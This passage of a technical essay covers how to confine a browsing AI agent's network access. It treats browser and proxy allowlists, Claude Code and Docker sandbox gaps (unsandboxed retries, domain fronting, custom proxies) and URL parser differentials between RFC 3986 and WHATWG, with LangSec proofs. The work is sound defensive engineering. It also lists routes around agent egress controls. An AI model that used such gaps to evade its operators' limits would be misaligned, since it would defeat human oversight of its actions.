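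Browsers can check more than the addresses of pages. Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) describes an experimental feature in which Chrome checks every connection a page starts against a list, including embedded resources, redirects, WebSockets, WebRTC and early name lookups. This is close to complete mediation. But the website supplies the list in a header it sends with the page, so the feature protects the site from code running on it and does not let an agent's operator confine the agent. The trial, scheduled for Chrome versions 148 to 151, at first covered only documents, not service workers or other background workers.

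One argument against checking the address in the browser is that the browser is too large a program to analyze in full, and it processes content from strangers. The earlier Playwright page tells users never to browse untrusted content with the tool, because a web page can escape the browser and execute code on the machine. That code can then switch off any check that runs with the same permissions.

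Where the check runs in the browser determines what can interfere with it. Iqbal's system runs code in the page's own JavaScript environment to record which script created each element, so it has to assume that the page's scripts don't tamper with that code. Moving the code into the browser would remove the need for that assumption. An extension is separate from the page, but its decisions hold only if no other extension interferes with the same requests. Meng and colleagues consider a change to the browser's own code the strongest option. That requires either the vendor's support or a customized browser that someone must keep up to date, so most operators have to use whatever policies the vendor provides.

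### Checking at a proxy

A proxy outside the browser can keep checking addresses even if a page is compromised, and one allowlist can cover the browser, the shell and every tool that fetches URLs. But the proxy has to be the only route out to the network. Many programs use a proxy because an environment variable or other setting specifies one, and a program that ignores the setting connects directly.

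Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from bypassing the proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the outside, and on macOS the operating system's sandbox blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, tools that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, cannot connect even to an approved host, and UDP traffic cannot leave. This restriction inconveniences some users, but without it a command could reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist by connecting directly.

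But the limit covers only shell commands. The built-in web-fetching and search tools follow separate permission rules, not the sandbox's list of allowed domains. The limit also doesn't cover hooks, which are commands the user configures to run at set points, or local connectors to other services. An operator who sees a short domain list in the sandbox settings could easily assume that it confines the whole agent. A rule that lets the fetching tool visit a domain also opens that domain to shell commands, but adding a domain to the sandbox's list does not open it to the fetching tool.

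Commands can also run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code may retry a failed command outside it, subject to the current mode's approval rules, and it runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start. Users can change the settings to forbid the retry and to make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime to put every tool behind a single boundary.

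Docker starts from that arrangement, with the entire agent inside a small virtual machine. Docker's *Policies* states that traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host machine, which applies the rules to every outbound request. Rules can permit other TCP traffic, such as SSH, by IP address and port, but they cannot permit UDP. Users choose an open policy, a balanced one that allows common development sites, or one that blocks everything they have not allowed. The earlier experimental version that Docker's *Network policies* describes allowed all destinations by default except private and local addresses. It called this setting "allowlist mode", so an operator who chose it by name got a denylist.

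Docker's proxy still has the two-parser problem on one route. A program in the sandbox can ask the host machine to open a URL in the user's own browser. Docker checks the URL against the policy first, but the browser runs outside the sandbox and parses the URL itself. On this route the proxy is in the same position as an agent framework, with the added risk that the user's browser may be signed in to other sites. Only agents that need this feature should have it.

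A proxy's main limitation is that encryption hides the rest of the request. Anthropic's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the client supplies, and it does not decrypt traffic by default. Anthropic and Docker warn about domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. Some hosting services then deliver the request to the second host. Browsers do not let page scripts set the header this requires, so domain fronting is mainly a concern for agents that can run their own programs.

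Decrypting the traffic exposes the second name. The proxy presents its own certificate to the browser, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. Docker's experimental version did this by default. Some applications accept only one specific certificate and fail behind such a proxy, so Docker offered a bypass that forwards their traffic unread and checks only the host and port. A decrypting proxy also receives the destination twice, once for the tunnel and once in the request inside it, and must refuse the request if the two differ. If it checks one and forwards according to the other, it creates a new parser differential. Every password also passes through the proxy in readable form, so its machine needs at least as much protection as the agent's.

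In return, a decrypting proxy can add credentials to requests as they go out. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a token, and the proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to hosts the operator has named for it. The proxy therefore decides whether to send the token based on the host in the outgoing connection, not on an earlier reading of the address. If the operator names no hosts, however, the proxy substitutes the token in requests to any host on the allowlist.

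### When a second layer helps

Several checks in a row are safer than one if each can only block requests. If a request must pass an allowlist check in both the framework and the proxy, adding the proxy can remove requests from the permitted set but never add any. To reach an unlisted host, an attacker would need an address that the framework misreads and a connection that the proxy misidentifies, and the proxy does not use the text that the framework misread. A second check that runs the same function on the same text adds much less, because any address that wrongly passes the first will also pass the second.

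Combining layers can weaken protection when one layer relaxes or replaces another's check. Docker's experimental proxy checked the host name and then the IP address it resolved to, but it skipped the second check for hosts the operator had explicitly allowed, which its documentation attributed to performance. An allowed name that later pointed to an internal machine would therefore have passed. Claude Code's proxy refuses approved names that resolve only to local addresses, such as a cloud metadata endpoint. However, it skips this check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, because the company's proxy looks up the name. Adding that proxy therefore removes a protection unless its administrator has configured an equivalent one.

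An operator can direct Claude Code's sandboxed traffic to a custom proxy, perhaps to inspect it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check then stop applying to that traffic. If the operator sets only one of the two proxy ports, a command can use either proxy, and the built-in proxy's lists do not limit traffic through the custom one. The custom proxy therefore has to enforce the complete policy before anyone switches it on. The operator also needs to lock the proxy port setting, because in some configurations a project's own settings file can supply the port.

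If a gateway decodes or normalizes an address after the framework has approved it, the canonicalization problem returns, so a later component must check the changed address and be able to block it.

Layers can also apply the same list entry differently. An entry for `example.com` covers subdomains in Docker's fetching tool but not in its sandboxes. If a request must pass both checks, the narrower one prevails and the agent only loses access to some pages. But if each check applies to a different tool, the agent can reach pages through one tool that it can't reach through the other. You can avoid this by generating both lists from a single source, with every host and wildcard written out in the form each product expects.

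For an agent on a server, the strongest arrangement available today puts the browser and all other tools behind an egress proxy with no other route out, sets the browser's own policy where the agent can't change it, and keeps the framework's check because its refusals are readable. Operators can then compare the layers' logs. When the framework approves a request and the proxy refuses it, the cause is often just an image host missing from the allowlist, but it may be the first sign that the two read the same address as different hosts. In that case, an operator who simply adds the refused host to the allowlist would be approving the attacker's host.

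## Choosing one URL parser

A check in the agent framework needs a parser to find the host in an address. Most programming languages include one, and developers tend to use it without asking which rules it follows. But browsers follow the WHATWG standard, many libraries are closer to RFC 3986, and most parsers deviate from both in some way, so the built-in parser may be wrong for the check.

### A grammar and a procedure

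RFC 3986, Berners-Lee's 2005 standard, is built around a grammar, a set of rules for which strings count as URLs. Denicola (2026), in a review of a proposed appendix to the WHATWG standard, points out that running the grammar on a piece of text only tells a program whether the text matches. The program can often infer the parts of the address from which rule matched which text, but Denicola calls that tricky to do consistently. The RFC also includes a regular expression, or search pattern, for splitting an address into parts. It has no procedure for recovering from text that doesn't match the grammar.

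The WHATWG standard is such a procedure. Its parser reads the text one character at a time and produces either a record with separate fields or a failure. For an ordinary web address, it works roughly as follows:

1. It removes spaces and control characters from both ends, and deletes tabs and line breaks anywhere in the text.
2. It reads the scheme. HTTP, HTTPS, FTP, WebSocket and file addresses have "special" schemes, for which the later steps are more forgiving.
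3. It skips the slashes after the scheme, however many there are, and counts a backslash as a slash.
4. It reads on to the next slash, question mark or number sign. If that stretch contains at-signs, everything before the last one is userinfo.
5. It decodes percent-encoded characters in the host, converts the result to lowercase ASCII, and treats the host as a numeric address if its last label looks like a number.
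6. It reads the port, path, query and fragment, and percent-encodes many characters that don't belong there instead of rejecting them.

The parser rejects some addresses, such as those with no host, an invalid port number or a forbidden character in the host.

For allowlists, the main differences between the standards are these:

| Subject | RFC 3986 | WHATWG standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs and line breaks | The grammar excludes them | The parser deletes them |
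| Slashes before the host | Exactly two | Any number, and backslashes count |
| At-signs before the host | At most one | Any number, and the last one ends the userinfo |
| Non-ASCII letters in the host | The grammar excludes them | The parser converts them to ASCII |
| Percent-encoding in the host | Decoding is a separate, optional step | The parser always decodes it |
| IPv4 addresses | Four decimal numbers | Also fewer parts, and octal or hexadecimal numbers |
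| Relative addresses | A separate step combines them with a base URL | The parser combines them as it reads |

Neither standard fully describes existing software. *URL Interop*, maintained by Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the command-line fetcher curl, compares the two standards with actual practice. It lists known problems for every part of a URL except the scheme and the query, and the query entry is still unwritten. For internationalized host names, Stenberg calls practice "a total mess" in which some programs may resolve the wrong network address.

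The RFC and WHATWG standards agree on a regular address like `https://docs.example.com/guides/start`. But a policy layer can't assume they agree on every address that matches the RFC's grammar. The grammar accepts a host in an unusual numeric notation, or one with percent-encoded letters, as a name. The WHATWG parser turns the numeric host into an IPv4 address and the percent-encoded host into a different name.

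### What researchers measured

The security researcher Orange Tsai drew wide attention to the problem in 2017 with a conference talk, *A New Era of SSRF*. Tsai showed that an attacker could forge requests from a server by exploiting disagreements between the URL parsers of popular programming languages. Tsai later described using parsing flaws to run code on GitHub Enterprise and on an Amazon system. These demonstrations were against particular targets, so they didn't establish how common such disagreements were.

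Claroty and Snyk took up that question in their 2022 study. By Claroty's count they examined 16 parsers, from the standard libraries of Python, Java, PHP, Go, Ruby and Perl to Chrome, curl and Wget. They sorted the unexpected behavior into five classes:

- **Scheme confusion:** the scheme is missing or malformed.
- **Slash confusion:** the address has an irregular number of slashes.
- **Backslash confusion:** the address contains backslashes.
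- **Encoded-data confusion:** the address contains percent-encoded characters.
- **Scheme mixup:** a program reads an address without the parser that its scheme requires.

Most of the eight vulnerabilities were open redirects, in which a trusted website can forward a visitor to a site the attacker picked. The vulnerabilities affected four extensions of the Python web framework Flask, a Ruby sign-in library and the monitoring product Nagios XI, among others. Developers patched all of them except those in unsupported Flask software. An open redirect is usually less serious than a forged request from inside a network, so the eight cases are better evidence of how often parsers disagree than of how much damage those disagreements cause.

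Claroty's account of Log4j, a Java logging library, is closer to the situation of a browsing agent. In December 2021, attackers could make Log4j load code from a server of their choice. One countermeasure restricted these lookups to an allowlist of hosts, which by default contained only the local machine. But Log4j checked the address with one Java parser and fetched it with another, and the two handled the number sign that begins a fragment differently. On some systems, mainly macOS, an address could therefore pass the check as the local machine while the lookup went to an outside host.

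Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos automated the comparison in *yoU aRe a Liar* (2022). They took 1,445 URLs from the test suites of widely used parsers and ran them through other parsers, covering eight in all. They counted 4,262 inconsistencies, 56% of which concerned the scheme, host or port. The combination with the fewest differences was Python's `urllib` on PHP's tests, and `urllib` still differed from the expected results on 29 of 124 URLs.

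Some of these differences decide where a request goes. For one address, based on a flaw that a JavaScript library had already fixed, four of the parsers extracted one host and the other four extracted another. Chrome was in one group and `urllib` in the other. Python's two best-known parsers, `urllib` and `urllib3`, also disagreed, so a developer can create a parser differential using only Python. Control characters inside a host produced five results: some parsers kept them, some encoded them, some dropped them, PHP replaced them with an underscore, and curl rejected the address.

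The total of 4,262 does not measure how often parsers disagree about links on real pages, because test suites collect odd addresses on purpose. It also includes cases where one parser rejected an address, which would normally block a request. Chrome differed from the expected result on 440 of the 497 addresses in the test suite of `whatwg-url`, a library written for the standard that browsers follow. A gap that large is probably due in part to how the tools reported their results.

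Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022) reached the same conclusion about hosts in a separate study, *Equivocal URLs*. They found that every parser they measured departed from the standards, and that in severe cases programs would contact different hosts for the same URL. They also used such URLs to get past Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, which classify URLs as safe or malicious. They attribute these differences to libraries being built to accept more addresses rather than follow a standard strictly.

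### What has changed in the libraries

All these measurements are at least four years old, and some of the parsers have improved. PHP has made the largest change. Its old function, `parse_url()`, followed neither standard. Máté, the developer who proposed a replacement, described the old one as "optimized for performance instead of correctness." The PHP Foundation's *PHP’s New URI Extension* (2025) gives an example in which the function reports the same digits as both the port and part of the path.

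PHP 8.5 has separate parsers for the WHATWG and RFC 3986 standards. The original proposal included only a WHATWG parser, but a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Add WHATWG compliant URL parsing API* objected that PHP's own code for fetching pages was based on RFC 3986. Adding only a WHATWG parser would have made it easy for developers to check an address by one standard and fetch it by the other. Developers can now choose the parser that matches the code making the request, but PHP doesn't require this.

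The new WHATWG parser also produces error records, each with a field that shows whether the parser rejected the address or corrected it automatically, according to PHP's manual page, *The Uri\WhatWg\UrlValidationError class*. A policy layer can therefore refuse every corrected address without detecting the irregularities itself.

In 2018, the curl project responded to Tsai's talk by opening its parser to other programs. Stenberg explains in *Don't mix URL parsers* that an application that already transfers data with libcurl, the library behind curl, can call the same parser for its checks. He also fixed a bug that the Claroty and Snyk researchers had found in how curl handled percent-encoded host names.

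But developers still face pressure to depart from the RFC, because users copy addresses from their browsers and expect them to work elsewhere. In a 2018 message on curl's mailing list, a developer wrote that the project had "reluctantly" come to accept one, two or three slashes after the scheme. Each such concession makes a tool more useful but leaves its behavior somewhere between the standards, where no document defines it.

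### How two standards defeated an allowlist at Google

Interactive demonstrations on Google's product pages for its cloud services sent their requests to a proxy, which attached an access token and forwarded them to the real service. The proxy accepted only addresses whose host was on an allowlist. *Fixing the Unfixable* (Schütz, 2021) reports that one irregular address passed the check and made the proxy send the request, including the token, to Schütz's own server.

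Schütz, an outside security researcher, inferred that the check most probably followed RFC 3986 while the request library followed the WHATWG standard. The check treated the first part of the address as userinfo and found a trusted host after it. The library ended the host earlier, so it found the attacker's host in the text the check had treated as userinfo. If that inference is right, neither parser was necessarily faulty.

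The token gave access to four of Google's cloud projects. Schütz could read internal details and put new code into the running application, but he stopped there and reported the flaw. The token was exposed because the proxy attached its credentials to every request that passed the check. An agent framework that adds sign-in headers after an allowlist check has the same weakness.

Google's first fix blocked the form of address in the initial bug report. Schütz tested the fix shortly before publishing and got past it within minutes with a small variation. Google fixed that too, but older versions of the proxy were still reachable at their own addresses, and one still had the original flaw and a working token. Google paid for the initial report and for each bypass. PortSwigger's *Now-patched API vulnerability allowed attacker to access sensitive resources* reported the flaw as fixed.

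Blocking one irregular form leaves all the other disagreements between the two parsers. An Apache authentication module had a similar flaw, and its fix, which SonarSource reproduces, converts backslashes to forward slashes before parsing, so the module parses URLs more like a browser in that one respect. This is a reasonable patch for existing software, but a new check can avoid the disagreement altogether by using the right parser from the start.

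Dropbox's *Defending against SSRF attacks (with help from our bug bounty program)* describes another case, in code that fetched team logos. An in-house library checked that the address belonged to one internal cluster, using the RFC's regular expression with slight changes to match browsers. A second helper then parsed the same address with Python's `urllib` before making the request. A parser that follows one standard with a few changes borrowed from the other matches neither, and probably only its developers know how it behaves.

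### The dispute over repair

Some developers blame the WHATWG standard for this kind of failure because its parser accepts malformed addresses. Leitschuh (2023) opened a thread in the standard's public issue tracker in March to collect security problems caused by parsing differences. The first entries were a request-forgery flaw at the US Department of State, a Google JavaScript library that selected the wrong host, and the Apache module.

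On January 3, 2026, RelunSec (2026) proposed adding an opt-in strict mode to the standard, in which the parser would reject malformed input instead of correcting it. RelunSec also asked for a note warning that normalization is unsafe for validation. In the proposal's central example, a filter rejects an address as malformed, but the parser then repairs the address and the request succeeds.

Van Kesteren (2026), the standard's editor, answered the same day, "If the filter rejects it, why does it get to go to the parser?" Van Kesteren wrote that the remedy is to use the same parser everywhere, which is the goal of the standard. Snell (2026), speaking for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, opposed any strict mode that departed from the standard but said Node.js would adopt a change if the standard made one. RelunSec replied that real systems mix parsers in practice,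 and asked for at least a security note and a way to validate addresses.

Van Kesteren is right about the example as written, since an address that the filter rejects should never be requested. The example makes more sense for a denylist, which can miss a forbidden address if it is spelled irregularly and the parser later repairs it. With an allowlist, repair is harmless if the check and the request use the same parser on the same text.

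RelunSec's reply is also right about practice, as the Dropbox case shows. But the proposal lists Python's `urllib` among the libraries that follow the WHATWG standard, which understates the problem. In Ajmani and colleagues' tests, `urllib` and Chrome extracted different hosts from the same address. A Python developer who relied on the proposal's description could build the mismatch it warns about.

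A developer who posts as The Moisrex suggested a simpler rule, under which servers accept an address only if the WHATWG parser returns it unchanged. This would catch many repairs, but it would also reject `https://example.com`, because the parser adds a slash to an address that consists only of a scheme and host. The rule would accept addresses with userinfo, such as `https://alice@docs.example.com/`, even though userinfo is what Browser Use's check misread. It would also accept some addresses that are invalid under RFC 3986, since the WHATWG parser leaves some characters in place that the RFC's grammar excludes.

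It would help if the parser reported its repairs to the calling program. Snell (2024) proposed this for the standard's JavaScript interface, through a valid-or-invalid flag, a list of errors or a strict mode. One objection in the discussion, *API mechanism for reporting validity errors*, was that a program can change a URL object after parsing, so validity is a property of the original text, not of the object. Van Kesteren (2024) wanted the use case worked out first. In late November 2026 the standard still had neither a strict mode nor a way for JavaScript programs to read validation errors. Its `canParse` function returns true for any address that the parser can repair, so it does not test whether the address is valid.

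Until recently, the standard was also inconsistent about what counts as a valid address. Denicola (2022) pointed out that it had two definitions, one in the rules for writing URLs and one implied by the parser's validation errors, and that nothing ensured they agreed. In July 2026 van Kesteren (2026) corrected several mismatches. Automated testing then revealed another, involving non-ASCII characters that the parser converts into a numeric address, and van Kesteren added a validation error for it. A strict mode based on validation errors would have been unreliable before these corrections and would be easier to build now.

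A single standard is unlikely in the near future. The WHATWG standard has long had the goal of replacing RFC 3986 (Gu, 2018), but McCombs (2023) argued that the standard should claim authority only over browsers. Larry Masinter, a co-author of the RFC, asked in 2021 for clear documentation of every difference between the two, calling it an important step toward making the RFC obsolete. Van Kesteren drafted an appendix for this purpose in July 2026, but it was not in the standard by late November. Stenberg wrote in 2022 that nobody was working on merging the specifications and predicted more reports of new URL problems. Stenberg advises using "one and only one" parser, or else parsing the address once and passing the separate parts along.

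### Which parser a browsing agent needs

A browser's parser determines where its requests go, so the builder of the policy layer has two sound choices. The check can use the browser's parser, or it can accept only addresses that every parser in the system reads the same way.

A check inside the browser already uses the browser's parser. A framework outside the browser can use a library that implements the WHATWG standard. This is easy in JavaScript, where the built-in `URL` class is designed to follow the standard. Many agent frameworks are written in Python, where the developer has to add such a library and make sure nobody later replaces it with `urllib`.

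A library that follows the same standard as the browser can still read an address differently. Either may have bugs, and because the standard changes, a browser that updates every few weeks may follow a newer version than a library the operator installed a year ago. The July 2026 corrections changed which addresses count as valid but not which host the parser finds, though a later revision could change the host too. An operator who uses a separate library has to update it together with the browser and test them against each other.

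The check must also use the same base URL as the browser. The base URL, usually the current page's address, is what a browser uses to complete a relative link. Van Kesteren (2024), in *undue base url influence*, describes how it also affects some malformed addresses that begin with a scheme such as HTTPS. If the base URL has the same scheme, the parser treats the rest of the text as a path on the current site. If the base URL has a different scheme, or there is no base URL, the parser takes the host from the text. A framework that parses a link without the page's address may therefore find a different host from the browser, even if both use identical code.

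The alternative is to accept only addresses that all parsers read alike, which doesn't depend on the framework's language or the browser's version. A domain allowlist needs to restrict only the part of the address up to the first slash after the host. If that part has a regular form, nothing after the slash can change the host under either standard. A suitable form is HTTPS, two forward slashes, no userinfo, an ASCII name that doesn't end in a number, an optional decimal port, and a slash. The path and query, which are often irregular on real websites, can then be left unrestricted.

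This choice makes the agent refuse some legitimate addresses, such as a pasted link with a stray space or a published address with a non-ASCII host name. None of the studies measured how often this happens on ordinary pages, so an operator should log refusals during a trial before deciding whether they are acceptable. Refusals are probably a small problem for addresses that the model writes, because the framework can return an error and the model can rewrite the address in the regular form. Links and redirects are harder to handle, since the agent can't correct a website's markup.

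The right parser for the check depends on what makes the request:

| What makes the request | Parser for the check |
|---|---|
| A browser | The browser's own, or a WHATWG library that the operator tests against it |
| A fetching tool built on libcurl | libcurl's URL interface |
| Another HTTP library | The parser that the library itself uses to connect |
| Several tools, or one whose parser is unknown | Any parser, after a test that admits only regular addresses |

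An agent with a browser and a Python fetching tool has two enforcement layers. If a single check serves both, it can't match both parsers on irregular addresses, so it should accept only regular ones. An agent that only browses can rely on the browser's parser alone, but checking that the addresses the model writes are regular adds little overhead and protects against a mismatch that an update might introduce.

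## Rejecting ambiguous addresses instead of repairing them

An allowlist check that accepts only regular addresses works only if every parser reads those addresses the same way. No finite set of tests can prove that they do. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research, looks for proofs instead. It treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language and requires a program to check that an entire input belongs to that language before using any of it.

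*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) addresses large systems that developers assemble from parts written by different people. Each part has to reject malicious input without misbehaving, and all of them have to interpret valid messages identically. The paper therefore recommends that developers write a grammar, a finite list of rules that determines which texts are valid, and check the whole input against it before acting. The valid texts make up a formal language, which developers should keep simple enough to show that two recognizers, programs that test whether a text belongs to the language, are equivalent.

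In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, who co-wrote the paper, explains why simplicity is needed. An engineer designs a bridge for a known range of wind speeds, but a parser has to withstand any input. It is safe only if the programmer can predict what it will do with each input.

The opposite habit is shotgun parsing, in which a programmer scatters checks through the code that processes the input and hopes that one of them catches each bad case. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL and estimated that LangSec practices would have prevented 35. It attributed 13 to shotgun parsing, 11 to code that processed invalid input or failed to reject it, and none to an overly complex input language. The survey is therefore better evidence for checking first and refusing invalid input than for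 keeping the language simple, which is supported mainly by mathematics. Its estimates and attributions are judgments in hindsight by advocates of the method.

### Languages simple enough to compare

A problem is decidable if some program always stops and gives the right answer. For an undecidable problem, mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist. Whether a program can compare two grammars depends on the class of language they describe:

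| Class | What a recognizer needs | Example | Can a program always tell whether two grammars accept the same texts? | Can it always tell whether one accepts everything the other does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Dates written as digits and hyphens | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack, and never a choice of moves | JSON, with its nested brackets | Yes | No |
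| Context-free | A stack, and the ability to guess | Texts that read the same backwards | No | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input | A file in which one field gives the length of another | No | No |

Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use nothing more complex than a deterministic context-free language, because beyond that class a program cannot always test whether two parsers accept the same inputs. An allowlist needs a different test, because a strict filter deliberately accepts fewer addresses than the browser. The developer needs to know whether the browser accepts every address the filter accepts and reads the same host from it. This is a reason to prefer a regular language, since a program can always test whether one regular language contains another, but cannot always do so for deterministic context-free languages.

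Two recognizers for regular languages are simple to compare. Each reads a text one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, some of which count as accepting. A program feeds both recognizers the same characters and records which pairs of states they can reach together. If they have *m* and *n* states, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search must end. If it finds no pair in which one recognizer accepts and the other refuses, the two accept exactly the same texts, so a finite search is enough to cover infinitely many addresses.

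These theorems are about grammars, not the code in a URL library. Momot and colleagues point to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave. A proof about a grammar therefore applies to a library only if developers generated the library's parser from that grammar or verified that the parser follows it. Otherwise, they have to rely on testing. Bratus said in 2020 that there was still no effective way to find parser differentials by fuzzing, which means testing with automatically generated inputs. *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025) has since presented a fuzzing method for this purpose.

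### Agreeing on the result as well as the input

Two parsers can accept exactly the same addresses and still find different hosts in them. A parse tree records how a parser divided a text into parts, such as a URL's scheme, host and path. Sassaman and colleagues describe a parse tree differential attack, in which an analyst gives two implementations the same input and lists the differences between their trees.

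They used the method to find serious flaws in the certificates that identify websites. In one, an attacker requested a certificate for a name that contained a null character, which some programs read as the end of the text. The certificate authority read the whole name, which ended in a domain the attacker owned, and signed the certificate. Vulnerable browsers stopped at the null character and accepted the certificate for the well-known site named before it. The authority and the browsers both accepted the name, so comparing only what each accepts would have missed the flaw.

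Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), began with a simple model in which two parsers accept the same valid text but build different trees. They then examined 18 published cases and found that the model left out much of what goes wrong. Four of their revisions bear directly on URLs:

- **The text is often invalid.** Both parsers accept something they should refuse, and each interprets it in its own way. A proof that two parsers agree on valid URLs therefore doesn't cover the malformed ones that a browser repairs.
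- **The trees can match while the meanings differ.** A proxy at GitLab and the server behind it divided a request into the same parts, but only the server obeyed a header that changed the type of request. The two URL standards differ in this way over hosts in unusual numeric notations.
- **The difference can arise after parsing.** In a flaw in F5's network equipment, two servers converted the same URL path to different canonical forms, which let a request through to a page that the first server was supposed to protect. Ali and Smith recommend comparing the converted forms too.
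- **An earlier layer can cause the difference.** In the video-conferencing program Zoom, two components disagreed about an invalid character encoding, and as a result one found a single message where the other found two. This is another reason to run an address filter after every other decoding step.

Ali and Smith also cite an older result that weakens the 2011 argument for stopping at deterministic context-free languages. A program can decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent, if "equivalent" means that they accept the same texts and build the same trees. The program puts brackets around whatever each rule produces. The brackets record the tree, so the trees match exactly when the bracketed grammars accept the same texts.

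This is stricter than an allowlist needs, since two grammars can divide a path differently and still agree on the host. A developer who cares only about the host can put brackets around the host alone. Regular grammars stay regular with those brackets, so the search through pairs of states will find any disagreement about where the host begins or ends.

### What complicates a URL

The general syntax of URLs is simple. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) classifies eleven common formats and places only URIs, the broader class of addresses that includes URLs, among the regular languages without qualification. But even a regular grammar can be ambiguous. In Berners-Lee's standard, four decimal numbers separated by dots can match both the rule for a numeric address and the rule for a name, so the standard includes an extra rule to choose the numeric address.

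Percent-encoding is simple to decode, but components can disagree about when to decode and how often. Browsers decode an address's host before checking it for forbidden characters. In an example from WHATWG, decoding reveals a number sign in the middle of a host, which makes the address invalid. A parser that checks before decoding would miss the number sign.

The scheme at the start of an address affects how the host is read. A recognizer can handle this with a separate set of states for each special scheme, which keeps the language regular but makes the comparison larger. The base URL is a bigger obstacle because, when it affects the host, analyzing the address text alone can't determine the host.

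Internationalized names require large Unicode tables that map some characters to others. The tables are finite, so they don't make equivalence undecidable, but both components must use the same version of the tables and apply the steps in the same order. Sivonen (2024) complained that this order is hard to work out from the URL standard. The check for forbidden characters comes after the mapping, but the Unicode specification makes a similar check look like a preliminary step. A developer who checks only before the mapping could miss a forbidden character that the mapping produces.

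### A small grammar for agent addresses

A developer can shrink the language a program accepts instead of proving that two large languages are equal. Sassaman and colleagues describe a tool called Dejector that did this for PostgreSQL database queries. It took the database's own grammar, removed every rule that a set of approved queries didn't need, and generated a recognizer from the rest. Several rival tools checked queries against a different SQL grammar, which their developers had not proved matched the database's. Dejector avoided that problem, but it worked with only one version of the database's parser.

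An address filter can shrink its language much further, because an agent that visits known websites needs very little of the URL syntax. The following grammar is smaller than the regular form recommended above, since it also leaves out ports:

```
address = "https://" host "/" rest
host    = one or more of ( label "." ), then top
label   = one run, or several runs joined by single hyphens
run     = one or more of a-z and 0-9
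top     = two or more of a-z
rest    = any number of visible ASCII characters
```

It accepts `https://docs.example.com/guides/start?lang=en#install` and returns `docs.example.com` as the host. It refuses many legitimate addresses, most of which are easy to rewrite:

| Refused address | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com` | No slash after the host | Add the slash |
| `https://Docs.example.com/` | Capital letter in the host | Use lowercase |
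| `https://alice@docs.example.com/` | Userinfo | Remove it |
| `http://docs.example.com/` | Not HTTPS | Use HTTPS if the site supports it |
| `https://docs.example.com:8443/` | Port | The operator adds this port to the grammar |
| `https://bücher.example/` | Letter outside ASCII | The operator adds the label's `xn--` form |
| `https://192.0.2.10/` | Numeric address | Use the site's name |
| `/guides/start` | No scheme or host | Combine it with the page's address first |

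The RFC and WHATWG standards find the same host in every address this grammar accepts. The proof is short:

1. Every accepted address begins with the same eight characters, so the host always begins at the ninth. The two slashes also make the base URL irrelevant.
2. The host contains only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and dots. It can't contain a slash, so the first slash after it marks its end.
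3. No at-sign or colon comes between those points, so neither standard finds userinfo or a port there.
4. The host has no percent signs, capitals or non-ASCII letters. It also has no `xn--` labels, because those need two hyphens in a row. Decoding, lowercasing and Unicode mapping therefore leave it unchanged.
5. The last label consists of letters, so neither standard treats the host as a numeric address.

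Both standards therefore return exactly the characters between the double slash and the next slash.

The grammar is stricter than the proof requires. It bans spaces and line breaks in `rest`, although neither could change the host under either standard. A line break could still cause errors in a program that copies the address into a line-based message such as an HTTP request. The ban on double hyphens also excludes some ordinary names that hosting services generate. If the allowlist contains such a name, the operator can add that exact label to the grammar as a fixed string, as with ports and `xn--` labels. Fixed strings keep the language regular, but the developer must recheck the proof for each addition.

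Host names with underscores need the same exception. Ali and Smith found that these names confuse developers because the rules allow underscores in domain names but not in host names. If the filter refuses them by default, it doesn't depend on which rules a library follows.

The filter must never silently correct an address, because the browser might still receive the original text, which the proof doesn't cover. When the filter refuses an address, the error message should identify the problem.

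This proves only that the two standards agree about regular addresses, not that an operator should refuse irregular ones. That is a recommendation, and its value depends on how much the agent loses by refusing them.

### The case for tolerance

Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, which is now called the robustness principle. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011), it was meant to help independently written network services work together. Browsers are tolerant in this way, so people can follow decades of badly written links without noticing the errors. A strict filter gives up some of that benefit.

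Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) reply in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that the principle never required programs to guess. Under a 1980 version, programs should tolerate technical errors "where the meaning is still clear", and under a 1989 version they should assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. The paper's revised principle begins, "Be definite about what you accept." Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus argue that a message's clarity depends on what other messages it could be confused with. By that standard, an irregular address has no clear meaning if two widely used parsers find different hosts in it.

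The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the development of internet standards, has moved in the same direction. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the board approved, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) write that tolerating unexpected input is no longer considered best practice in all scenarios. They describe how tolerance can reinforce itself. Programs accept an error, other software comes to depend on it, and every new program then has to accept it too. The extra slashes that curl's developers reluctantly allowed fit this pattern. The board's approval was not unanimous, because of concerns about how broadly the guidance applies.

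They distinguish programs that guess from a specification that permits many forms and defines precisely how to handle each one. The WHATWG standard is the second kind, so their argument is not an objection to it. Browsers can be lenient and still agree if they all follow the standard.

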